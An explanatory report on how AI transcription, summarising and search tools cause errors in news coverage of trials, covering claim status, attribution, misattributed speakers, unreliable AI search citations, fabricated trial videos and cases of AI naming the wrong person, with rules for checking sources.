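# Reliability of AI-assisted news coverage of trials and technical disputes

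## What accurate coverage of a dispute requires and where AI enters the work

AI-assisted news coverage is reporting in which software does part of the work that reporters and editors once did. The software transcribes recordings, finds and summarizes documents, and drafts the article or script. Newspapers, podcasts and video channels all use it to some degree. AI assistants, meaning chatbots and search features such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer the public's questions about the news with no journalist in between.

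Trials and technical disputes are hard to cover accurately. During a trial, or while specialists still disagree over whether a security flaw is real, most of what there is to report is claims people have made about one another, and some of those claims will turn out to be false. A reporter can still cover them accurately, but only by keeping track of who made each claim and how well it has been established.

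### Claim status

A statement's claim status is how far it has been established. The lowest status is an allegation, which one party has made against another and no court or other competent body has established. A statement has a higher status if a witness has testified to it, a judge has ruled on it, a jury or court has found it to be true, or someone outside the dispute has independently confirmed it. The US federal courts are a convenient model because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *A Journalist's Guide to the Federal Courts* lays out the stages for reporters. Procedure elsewhere differs in detail.

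A case opens with an accusation. In a civil case, a plaintiff files a complaint. In a criminal case, an investigator may write a complaint, a prosecutor may file a charging document called an information, or a grand jury may return an indictment. An indictment carries less weight than the word suggests. At least 12 of the 16 to 23 grand jurors must find probable cause, but only prosecutors present evidence to them, and neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is in the room. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, calls an indictment a "formal accusation". Everything in it is an allegation, including the parts that prosecutors write as statements of fact.

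At trial, the lawyers first make opening statements, telling the jury what they believe the evidence will show. A quotation from an opening statement has no higher status than the indictment. Witnesses then testify under oath, and the other side cross-examines them, which can undo their testimony within the same day.

Judges rule on particular issues throughout a case, and their rulings are often narrower than the headlines about them. For example, a party may request summary judgment, which would decide the case without a trial. A judge who refuses has decided only that something remains to be tried, not that the plaintiff is right. If the judge grants the request in full, the case ends without a jury verdict.

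A verdict's meaning depends on the standard of proof. To convict, a criminal jury must agree unanimously that the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury decides whether the plaintiff's claims are more likely true than not. An acquittal therefore does not establish that the events never happened, a civil verdict against someone is not a criminal conviction, and a deadlocked jury has made no finding.

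The judgment is the court's own decision resolving the case, and it can differ from the verdict. For example, a federal judge may acquit a defendant whom the jury has found guilty, and prosecutors may then appeal. An appeals court hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. It looks mainly for legal error, and it generally overturns findings of fact only if they were "clearly erroneous". It can therefore overturn a conviction because the trial judge instructed the jury wrongly on the law, even though nobody has decided that the defendant's account was true.

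An invented case shows how the wording should move with the status. Prosecutors say that the treasurer of a pension fund stole $2 million.

| Stage | Status of the claim | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or charge | Allegation | "Prosecutors accuse the treasurer of stealing $2 million." |
| Testimony | One witness's sworn account | "An accountant testified that the treasurer ordered the transfers." |
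| Ruling on evidence | No change; the judge has decided only what the jury may see | "The judge admitted the bank records." |
| Verdict | Finding by a jury | "The jury found the treasurer guilty of theft." |
| Judgment | Decision of the court | "The court sentenced the treasurer to four years." |
| Appeal | The finding stands unless the appeals court sets it aside | "The treasurer is appealing against the conviction." |

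Most cases end before trial. Nearly 90 per cent of federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea, which comes with a statement of what the defendant admits to doing. Most civil cases end in a pretrial ruling or a settlement. A reporter cannot tell from a settlement alone who was right, and the parties may keep its terms secret.

Claims in technical disputes go through a looser version of the same stages. Suppose a company announces that its researchers can break a widely used encryption scheme. Until somebody else has examined it, this announced result deserves the same caution from a reporter as an allegation. It will often arrive as publicity. In Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), a survey of journalists by a public-relations software company, 66 per cent of respondents named press releases, pitches and media kits among the sources they rely on most for story ideas. Next comes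 expert assessment, when specialists read the work and judge whether the method could succeed and what it would affect. The last stage is replication or proof, when other people carry out the attack themselves or, if the claim is mathematical, check the proof by hand or with a proof-checking program.

No judge declares each new stage of a technical dispute, and the order can vary, since a checked proof may arrive on the same day as the announcement. Each step also settles only the exact statement tested, so a team that breaks a weakened version of the scheme has not confirmed that the full version is broken.

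### Attribution

"Prosecutors accuse the treasurer of stealing $2 million" is true if prosecutors made that accusation, even if the jury later acquits or the money turns up in a mislabelled account. On the day of the indictment, no reporter is in a position to say "The treasurer stole $2 million." The two sentences differ in attribution, the words that tell the audience who made a claim and where. A reporter who leaves out the attribution makes the prosecutors' claim without their evidence or their burden of proof.

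Where a statement was made matters as much as who made it. If a lawyer makes a point in a filing and repeats it on the courthouse steps, and a witness then swears to it, those are three different events. Federal judges do not give interviews about active cases, so a reporter can learn a judge's opinion only from open court or a written decision. An editor should be suspicious of a sentence about what "the judge believes" with no hearing or ruling behind it. Coverage also needs dates, because "faces charges" stops being accurate on the day the court dismisses the charges.

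A script can attribute every line and still mislead, by giving the accusation five minutes and the denial five seconds, or by leaving out that the case is at its first stage. But no report of an allegation can be accurate without attribution, and software that shortens a text can easily drop the short words that attribute a claim, an error called attribution loss.

### How a language model writes

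Most of the drafting and summarising tools run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the passage is complete. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often right, but the basic loop does not check sentences against a court file. "The jury found" and "the prosecution said" are both fluent continuations, and which one appears depends on the text the model is given and the patterns it learned in training.

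A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source material does not support. If a summary of a hearing gives a witness's correct job title, but nobody mentioned the title at the hearing, the title is a hallucination by this definition even though it is true.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to base a model's answers on a record. The system divides documents into passages, searches for the ones that best match the question, and places them in the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, often with links. This helps a great deal, if only because it gives a person something to check the answer against, but the answer can still be wrong. The search may return an out-of-date document, such as the indictment of someone whom a jury has since acquitted. A passage from page 40 of a legal brief may come without the phrase "the plaintiff contends", which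 appeared on page 38. The model can also misstate a passage even when the search finds the right one.

### Where AI enters the work

In coverage of the treasurer's trial, AI could be used at almost every step. Speech-recognition software transcribes the court's audio or the press conference outside, and may drop a "not". An AI search tool looks for earlier filings and may miss the defence's response. A model condenses an 80-page brief into ten lines and is likely to cut the qualifications. When a model turns the notes into a podcast script, it may add motives and causes that no witness described to make the story smoother. A rewrite for a shorter video could change "accused of taking" to "took".

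Other outlets then aggregate the story, writing their own versions from the first report without doing any new reporting. If the first report contains a mistake, ten outlets repeating it can look like ten independent confirmations. Finally, a member of the public asks an AI assistant what the treasurer did, and the assistant composes an answer from whatever it retrieves.

Each step uses the previous step's output, so an editor who finds that the script matches the summary still doesn't know whether the transcript is accurate.

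The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey from late 2024, found that transcription and captioning ranked first among 31 tasks, with 49 per cent of UK journalists using AI for it at least monthly, compared with 22 per cent for story research. The report suggests that language tasks may top the list because people worry less about accuracy problems there than in fact-checking or breaking news. That may be true for a feature interview, but accurate transcription matters more in trial coverage, where the exact words of the testimony are often the story.

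### Four levels of delegation

The risk also depends on how much of the job a person keeps. It helps to separate four levels.

At the lowest level of involvement, AI finds passages, and a reporter reads them in the original and writes the report. The main danger is omission, since the reporter cannot weigh a filing that the search did not return. The tool may also bring up the wrong case or a superseded ruling. Invented quotations are unlikely to reach the audience if the reporter copies from the document and not from the tool's paraphrase.

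A person who rewrites an AI draft starts with the AI's selection and ordering of the important points. Rewriters tend to fix sentences that read badly, so a sentence that reads well but states an allegation as fact can survive. Rewriting can also move the story further from what the witness said, because it paraphrases a paraphrase.

When AI drafts and a person only approves, the possible errors also include invented names, figures and quotations. Hallucinations read fluently, so an approver who reads only for sense is unlikely to notice them. An editor who has only the draft can spot a contradiction but cannot see that a claim has no source. The value of approval therefore depends largely on how much time the approver spends checking the draft against the record.

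At the last level, AI publishes without review. The audience is exposed to all of these errors, and no editor notices when a correct statement becomes outdated. Automated aggregation sites can work this way, and AI assistants do so by design. An assistant may also word its answer differently for each person who asks, so there is no single text to correct.

In practice the middle levels are hard to tell apart. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), a post edited by Abu-Fadel for the trade site The Media Copilot, carries a notice that AI drafted it and editors revised it. The post condenses Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), itself a digest of a survey report. According to the post's photo caption, AI use for information "nearly doubled in a year", but the figures in the text are 24 per cent and 38 per cent, a rise of a little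 under 60 per cent. Another sentence begins "The supplied source does not address", which sounds like a note to whoever gave the model its material. An outsider cannot tell whether the model or a person wrote the caption, but either way the error got past an editor who had the right figures on the same page.

A newsroom may also misjudge how much its journalists use AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which UK journalists used AI themselves, but eighth among the uses they saw at their main outlet. The Reuters Institute's researchers think some journalists may be uncomfortable telling colleagues that they use it. Only 44 per cent said their outlet had rules on human oversight and control of AI.

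### How many people and journalists use AI for news

The broadest audience figures come from the Digital News Report 2026. Researchers surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for it, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. One chapter, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported no rise in the UK and the US.

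How people use chatbots for news bears directly on disputes. The most common use is asking a follow-up question, which 42 per cent of users do, and 33 per cent ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. In the 27 markets where researchers asked, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the sources, so probably about half of users, or fewer, regularly see the reporting behind the answer.

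The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a separate survey in nine countries, also supports this. Simon, one of its authors, reports that 9 per cent used AI for news across the six countries with earlier data, up from 6 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2024. Many more people encounter AI answers without seeking them out. In the past week, 57 per cent had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries on any subject, not only news, and search engines were a main route. Google withholds its AI summaries from some searches on breaking stories, but they can still appear in response to background questions, and people are likely to have many of these during a trial that lasts for weeks.

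The most recent figures on journalists' own use of AI come from a Cision survey in January and February 2026. Of 1,899 respondents in 19 markets, 21 per cent said they did not use generative AI tools, down from 33 per cent the year before (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time*). Some 43 per cent had used the tools for research or fact-checking, 41 per cent to transcribe or summarise interviews and audio, and 27 per cent to create content. Cision drew the respondents from its own media databases, which include influencers and bloggers, so the figures are a rough guide to AI use in newsrooms.

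The UK survey has a sounder sample, 1,004 journalists broadly representative of the profession, but it is two years old and counts every kind of AI. It found that 56 per cent used AI at least weekly and 10 per cent used it to generate first drafts at least monthly. Journalists reported more use when they saw a list of specific tasks than when they answered one general question. These figures are all self-reported and don't measure the share of published articles that AI wrote, which researchers estimate with detection software.

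## Collecting the record from transcripts, search answers and other outlets' reports

Even a careful summary of a trial will repeat any error in the material it is based on.

A criminal case in Michigan shows how small the original error can be. Detectives interviewed a man named Smith the day after his arrest, and prosecutors later gave the defence and the court an AI-generated transcript. In it, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) explains that police have to stop an interrogation only if the suspect unambiguously asks for a lawyer. Berg ruled that Smith had not done so and refused to suppress the interview.

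If a reporter had given that transcript to a summarising tool, the summary "Smith told detectives he needed a lawyer, but they kept questioning him" would have been faithful to the transcript but would have falsely accused the detectives. A podcast script could then have repeated the accusation without misstating the summary. The judge did warn that no court reporter had verified the transcript and that the government had supplied it only "for convenience in following the audio recording" (quoted in Patrice, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*). Without that warning, the file would look like any other transcript.

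### Ranking the sources

Sources for a trial report differ in what they can establish. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is:

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order or judgment | What the court decided on that date, and why | That the decision still stands |
| Docket filing | What a party alleged, denied or asked for, in its own words | That any of it is true |
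| Official transcript | What people said in court, and who said it | That a witness told the truth |
| Reporter in the room | What happened, within minutes, including things no transcript shows | The exact wording of a long answer |
| Another outlet's report | What that outlet published, and where to look next | Anything the outlet did not see or read for itself |
| Social video | That somebody posted it | That the scene ever took place |

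A filing ranks above a transcript because it is the party's own text, while a transcript is a person or program's version of what people said. For a witness's exact words, though, the transcript is the better source, and the court's audio is better still where it is public.

Even the top source, a court's own ruling, needs a date, because a higher court may later overturn it. In a Muncie case, the Indiana Supreme Court voted 3–2 to throw out a man's serious felony conviction over a fatal fentanyl overdose because the trial court had violated his right to confront a key witness (The Indiana Lawyer, *Split Indiana Supreme Court vacates conviction related to fatal drug overdose*). A reporter who had only the original judgment would still call him a convicted felon. An order can also contain mistakes. In an Evansville business dispute, the losing side's lawyers allege in an appeal brief that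 the trial judge's order cites a case that does not exist, according to Indy Politics' *Indiana Judge's Order Cites Nonexistent Case*. Even if they are right, the order still shows what the court decided.

Filings, including those by prosecutors, deserve more suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that California's Courts of Appeal decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four Nevada County criminal cases, with possible sanctions against the district attorney. Patrice reported in June 2026 that one public tracker of AI hallucinations in court listed over 1,600 cases. So a reporter can safely write that a party cited a precedent, but should look the precedent up before writing that it exists.

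A copy of a docket, the court's running list of filings and rulings in a case, also goes out of date. Free sites copy dockets from PACER, the federal courts' paid records system. Justia's *Derrick Smith v. Michigan State Police, et al* (2026) carries a notice that the site last retrieved the docket on 27 May 2026 and that PACER may have a newer listing. An AI search tool is more likely to reach the free copy than PACER, and may leave the notice out of its answer.

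A more basic drawback of official transcripts is that they arrive late. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan publishes a list of transcript requests, which includes 7-day, 14-day and 30-day orders from early November 2026. Someone who ordered a 30-day transcript on 4 November for a plea hearing held on 2 November could expect to wait until December. For most of a trial, the best available source for testimony is a reporter who was in the room and took good notes.

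Not every document headed "transcript" legally counts as one. In a July 2026 decision published by FindLaw (2026), the Indiana Tax Court found that a transcript met neither the content nor the timing requirements of the state's statute, and denied the motion that depended on it. The question of who made a transcript is likely to come up more often. In December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare transcripts of depositions, which are sworn testimony given out of court. According to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026), lawyers will probably use more AI as a result.

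### When the transcript names the wrong speaker

The Smith transcript got a word wrong. A transcript can also have every word right and still credit the words to the wrong person.

On 23 July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals decided the appeal of Williams, who was convicted of selling drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. In a footnote, Judge Paul Felix pointed out that the official trial transcript attributed statements by the State and Williams to the wrong speakers, including the trial court and the bailiff. Felix thought generative AI had probably helped prepare the transcript. He wrote that anyone who uses such tools must proofread the result before it enters the record.

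Attributing words to the wrong speaker can change the status of what was said. Suppose a prosecutor asks the judge to exclude a witness, a request the judge may refuse. If a transcript attributes the prosecutor's words to the judge, a summary may well report them as a court decision. If a transcript attributes a defence lawyer's objection to someone else, a reporter might write that the defence did not object.

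Felix inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors and named no tool. The headline of 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* is more definite than his inference. Felix was also unsure who had really spoken. According to Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged*, his footnote uses "presumably" for two of the three errors. A reporter with only the transcript would have to guess too, as the appeals court did.

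Transcription software commonly handles words and speakers separately. One model turns sound into text. Another cuts the recording into short stretches, computes numbers that describe the voice in each one, and groups the stretches with similar numbers. This process, called diarization, produces labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", which a person, or a language model guessing from context, then replaces with names.

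Each step can fail in a courtroom. When two lawyers talk at once, one stretch of audio contains two voices. A single word such as "Objection" gives the software very little sound to analyze. Someone who steps away from the microphone sounds different and may get a new label or somebody else's. If the software merges two similar voices under one label, whoever adds the names will attribute both people's words to one of them. Prevail, which sells human-checked transcripts and so has an interest here, fairly points out that automated systems tend to guess at such moments instead of flagging them for a person to check.

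An editor can easily catch some of these errors without the audio by checking whether the words fit the speaker's role. A speaker label is wrong if it has a bailiff objecting, and probably wrong if it has a judge making a motion. This check would not catch a swap between two prosecutors, or between two witnesses who gave similar evidence. The court's minutes can help, because they usually record which side made a motion and how the judge ruled.

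Someone should listen to the recording of anything a script will quote, starting several seconds before the quotation, because the crucial word may come first, as it did in the Smith interview. The word "not", numbers, names and whether a sentence is a question or a statement are all worth listening to twice. Reporters who record their own interviews or press conferences can prevent many errors by giving each speaker a microphone and recording each microphone on its own channel, so that the software does not have to separate the voices.

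### How AI search chooses and cites its sources

A reporter who has no transcript yet may ask an AI search tool what happened in court. The tool answers from some of the web pages it can reach, but its links are not a full record of those pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, summarises earlier audits which found that the pages a tool appears to visit can differ from those it cites. The audits also found that Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini draw on largely different sources.

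In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the best-known early test of AI search tools, which is now mainly of historical interest. It gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked each for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The test used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and every excerpt could be traced within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Perplexity did best, with 37 per cent wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times.

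Two faults the Tow Center found matter particularly for coverage of trials. Some tools invented web addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Others cited a copy of an article on a site such as Yahoo News instead of the original, and a copy may lack corrections the original publisher has since made. The researchers ran each query once and did not claim that the task resembled ordinary use.

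Chatbots did much better in a newer test that asked them questions about the news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages over two weeks in February 2026, all about details in that day's BBC reports. The average score was 88 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6 per cent. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 70 per cent. The lower figure is probably closer to what a reporter typing a question would get. The scores do not measure progress since the Tow Center's test, which had chatbots name the source of an excerpt.

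The breakdown of the 1,497 errors is more useful than the scores. In 39 per cent of them, the chatbot had not found relevant material. In another 33 per cent, it had found a page on the right topic with different details and accurately repeated those. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language page that said 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. Chatbots misread the correct source in only 3 per cent of the errors. Three AI models sorted the errors and all agreed on just over half, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failures to find the right source outnumber misreadings by so much that this uncertainty matters little.

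This is the Smith problem again, with a search engine instead of transcription software. It may well be worse for trials than for news in general, because the searches that found nothing were mostly about local events and people whom few outlets had covered, and an ordinary criminal trial in a county court consists almost entirely of such events and people. By contrast, Suzgun and colleagues point out that the BBC is easy to find on the web.

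The wording of a reporter's question also affects accuracy. When the researchers planted a small false detail in the English-language questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. In the pension-fund case, a reporter who asks "Why did the judge rule that the treasurer took the money?" assumes a ruling that may not exist, and can avoid this by asking "What has the court decided so far?"

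Citations are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the same test, the chatbots that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate, although a sample of six models can rule out only a strong link. Law and business partly determine which outlets a chatbot cites. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) attributes much of the difference to whether each company respects the BBC's restrictions on automated copying. An answer may therefore omit the outlet with the best court reporter for reasons unrelated to that outlet's reporting.

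Paywalls can have the same effect. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked four models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. The models covered some of the distinctive reporting in paywalled articles nearly as often as in free ones (64 against 70 per cent), in most cases by finding a free version of the story elsewhere. Although 52 per cent of answers linked to a Canadian news site, only 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text. The same weakness lowered sourcing scores in the EBU and BBC study of AI assistants. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74 to 97 per cent of answers, but a model can repeat a name from the question without having taken the facts from that outlet.

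A page cited in a search answer may itself have been written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four search tools and ran the text of the cited pages through an AI detector, which classified about 16 per cent of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 per cent for Gemini, 9.4 per cent for Perplexity and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. These may be underestimates, because the detector missed about 31 per cent of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. AI-written pages are not necessarily wrong, but a reporter who finds the same claim on a cited page may only have found another AI-generated summary.

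### Invented trial coverage

So far the errors have been accidents. Some publishers make up trial news on purpose, because it brings in views.

During the 2025 trial of the music producer Sean Combs in New York, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified 26 YouTube channels that mixed false claims with AI-generated material about the case. Their roughly 900 videos about Combs had drawn nearly 70 million views over 12 months. One of the channels, Pak Gov Update, had previously covered public pensions in Pakistan. It then posted a nearly 30-minute video with AI narration and television news clips. The thumbnail showed the rapper Jay-Z in tears beside the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which he had never said, and the video contained nothing new from him.

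Many thumbnails showed celebrities on the witness stand, according to *AI videos push Combs trial misinformation, researchers say*, a report from the news agency AFP published by The Star. Those images alone should have made a reporter suspicious. Federal court rules forbid photographing or broadcasting criminal proceedings, so no genuine photograph of a witness testifying at the trial should exist. YouTube told AFP that it had terminated several of the channels under its spam policies.

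A later Indicator investigation identified 24 channels, with over 1.7 billion views between them, that posted only or mainly AI-generated courtroom, legal or police-camera content. Two other channels showed a fake version of the former special counsel Jack Smith reading scripts about legal trouble for allies of Donald Trump, and gained more than a million views. Some of the 24 put an AI voice over real footage or alternated real clips with invented ones, so a viewer who recognised a genuine clip could easily have trusted the rest. Some videos carried YouTube's notice about altered or synthetic content, others had no label, and a few were wrongly labelled "Auto-dubbed". View counts include repeat viewing and don't measure how many people believed what they saw.

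A reporter has to check an invented courtroom scene differently from a careless summary, even when both contain the same false sentence. A careless summary starts from a real hearing, so anyone with the recording or the order can find where it went wrong. For an invented scene, a search for the case number, judge and hearing date will turn up either nothing or a real case in which the scene never happened. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of error they are looking at, so a reporter who has shown only that a claim is false should not call it a fabrication.

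### How errors spread

Aggregators and search tools handle both kinds of falsehood in much the same way because both arrive as text, such as a headline, video title or caption file. A warning label beside a video player may not be included with that text. Material from video sites can reach search answers. Among the 25 sites that the tools cited most in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, social media sites, including YouTube and Reddit, received 8.8 per cent of the citations. The audit did not look for fabricated trial videos, so it cannot show how many reach search answers.

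Ordinary aggregation involves a longer chain of sources. Hoodline's *Indy Toddler’s Fentanyl Death Leaves Mom Facing Neglect Rap* (2026), which the site labels "AI Assisted", takes its details from the television station WTHR, which took them from court documents. The article properly attributes the accusation to prosecutors and names WTHR. But it also refers to "court documents reviewed by prosecutors", which could mean that prosecutors approved what the police had written, or could be a garbled way of saying that journalists had read the file. Resolving this requires checking WTHR's story or the documents. The next outlet to rewrite the article will probably keep only one reading. Aggregators can also add their own errors, as when one put an Irish broadcaster's photograph on a report of another man's case.

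When several outlets repeat a claim, it can look independently confirmed even if they all copied it accurately from one source. Indicator, AFP and The Star all published the figure of 70 million views for the Combs videos, and a search tool could cite all three, but the figure came from a single count by Indicator. AFP did add original material, a statement from YouTube. An editor therefore has to count sources separately for each claim, because one article can mix original and second-hand reporting.

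AI summaries of court decisions can save time if readers use them to find the decisions themselves. The Indiana Lawyer (2026) publishes short summaries of appeals rulings with a notice that AI helped create them and an editor reviewed them. Each summary names the judges and lawyers, which makes it easy to find the full opinion, the text that a script should quote.

### Rules for accepting a source

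1. Take a court's decision from the signed order, and check the court's own docket on the day of publication for anything that changes it.
2. Use a filing to show what a party claimed. Look up any case or document it cites before repeating what the party says about it.
3. Find out who made a transcript and whether anyone certified it. Listen to the recording before quoting. If the transcript is uncertified and no recording is available, ask someone who was in the room, and don't put the words in quotation marks until that person confirms them.
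4. Never cite an AI search answer as the source. Open the linked page, find the passage, and follow it back to the order, filing or person it came from. An answer that finds nothing does not show that nothing exists.
5. Trace a report by another outlet to its origin, and count origins when deciding whether a claim has a second source. If the trail stops at an outlet that does not explain how it knows, attribute the claim to that outlet or leave it out.
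6. Use a social video only after matching it to a real case, a hearing date and a recording from the court or a broadcaster known to have been there. First check whether that court allows cameras at all.
7. Save a copy of each source with the date and time of access, because dockets, web pages and AI answers all change.

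## Wrong names, roles, figures and quotations

Even with reliable source documents, a language model can produce a draft that accuses the wrong person, reports a demand for money as an award, or quotes words that nobody said. These errors are easy to settle because someone with the source open can check a name, number or quotation in a minute or two, without judging whether the sentence is fair.

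### Names and roles

A trial report names the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge and, in the byline, the reporter, all close to a description of the crime. Grammar and page layout show each person's role, but software can lose either kind of information and mix the roles up.

In 2024 the aggregation site Hoodline ran a headline that began "San Mateo County DA charged with murder", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The district attorney's office had charged someone else. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* gives a probable explanation. The office had announced the case on X from an account called "San Mateo County District Attorney", in a post that opened with the accused man's name. In plain text, the account name runs straight into his name and looks like his job title.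 A Bluesky user inferred this without inside knowledge, and Hoodline's wording is consistent with it, since it gives the man's full name directly after the title.

Anyone who looked up the office would have found that the district attorney was Stephen Wagstaffe. The story itself was also suspicious because it said the district attorney's office had helped arrest its own head but never mentioned a conflict of interest. An editor who checked only the attribution would have missed the error, since Hoodline correctly credited the news to the office's official account.

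A model can also link a name to a crime because the two often occur together. Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials around Tübingen in Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, which described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, citing the broadcaster SWR, quotes one answer as saying that he "confessed in court, was ashamed and remorseful". The answer reads like an ordinary court report, with the defendant's age and home district, but has Bernklau's name in place of the defendant's.

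In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes Copilot's false accusations against Bernklau to word statistics. He says Bernklau's byline appeared on so many stories about abuse and fraud that words about those crimes became the most likely to follow his name. This is plausible, but Thorne had to assume that the articles were in the training data. Copilot also cited web pages, so whatever it retrieved may have contributed. Its links were little help in checking the claims, and included a video of a footballer singing the national anthem, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

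A journalist ran into the same problem in 2023 after asking ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. According to the law firm Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary named a radio host, Mark Walters, as the defendant and accused him of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Thorne suspects that the model connected him with the foundation because his show promotes gun ownership.

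People who share a name are at particular risk, because a blurb can confuse them even if each statement in it is true of one of them. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Microsoft's search engine Bing generated a blurb that merged Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, with Jeffrey Battle, one of a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban.

An AI-assisted article can misidentify a person whom its source does not name. In October 2023 BNN Breaking, a site based in Hong Kong, used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report that an Irish broadcaster was facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. A court order barred the press from naming the man. BNN's version carried a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish DJ with no connection to the case. Microsoft's portal MSN displayed the article for hours on the default homepage of the Edge browser in Ireland.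 The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024) concludes that the software presumably matched the text with a generic picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster".

According to The Journal's *Dave Fanning files defamation case over publication of news story*, BNN's article said legal restrictions prevented it from identifying the broadcaster on trial, but the text appeared beneath a recognisable picture of Fanning. An editor comparing the text with the original might have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the choice of picture. The actual defendant was later acquitted of all charges.

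BNN asked its staff to check the tool's output, but the tool came to produce hundreds and then thousands of stories a day. The founder told one journalist to concentrate on the stories with many readers, which meant checking them after those readers had seen them.

Someone checking a script should confirm each name and role from a first-hand source or, failing that, from an established outlet whose reporter was there. They should drop anything they cannot confirm. For a defendant, the first-hand source is the charging document. The script should match it on the full name and at least one other detail, such as age or home town, because of cases like the two Battles. For an official, the office's website is usually enough.

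It also helps to list everyone in the script beside their role in the case. The list makes it easier to notice a mistake that can look normal in a sentence, such as a prosecutor named as the defendant. A photograph identifies someone just as a name does, so it needs the same confirmation. If a court has forbidden the press to name a defendant, the safe choice is a picture of the courthouse.

### Figures

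Some errors in figures are simple copying mistakes. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents, includes CNET's correction in January 2023 of 41 of 77 finance stories drafted by the technology site's in-house AI tool. The smaller faults included transposed numbers and incomplete company names, even though editors had worked on the drafts before publication. The tool is so old that this rate is little guide to how current models perform.

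Legal reports are prone to a subtler error, giving the right number but misdescribing what it represents. Court documents, and press releases about them, contain many large numbers for what might happen or what somebody wants. Often only a word or short phrase, such as "seeks" or "if convicted", makes this clear, and a model's summary may drop it while keeping the number.

One paragraph can contain several details that are easy to get wrong. Criminal Legal News' *News in Brief* describes a Florida case in which a woman faces 113 felony counts of computer crimes. Investigators say she illegally accessed a database 246 times. Her bond is $1.14 million, and her sentence "could exceed 560 years" if she is convicted. The last figure appears to assume about five years per count. It is a poor guide to the time she would serve, because a jury may convict her on only some counts and a judge may let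 the sentences run at the same time.

The middle column below gives invented examples of careless rewrites that distort these figures and two sums from *Defamation in the AI Age*, a review of AI cases by the law firm Haynes Boone.

| What the source supports | Careless rewrite | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million | "Battle won $25 million from Microsoft" | "Battle asked for $25 million" |
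| The parties to a copyright case agreed to settle for $1.5 billion | "A jury awarded $1.5 billion" | "The parties settled for $1.5 billion" |
| Potential sentence of over 560 years | "She is expected to serve 560 years" | "The maximum sentences add up to more than 560 years" |
| 113 felony counts charged | "She committed 113 felonies" | "Prosecutors charged her with 113 felony counts" |
| Bond of $1.14 million | "The court fined her $1.14 million" | "Her bond is $1.14 million" |

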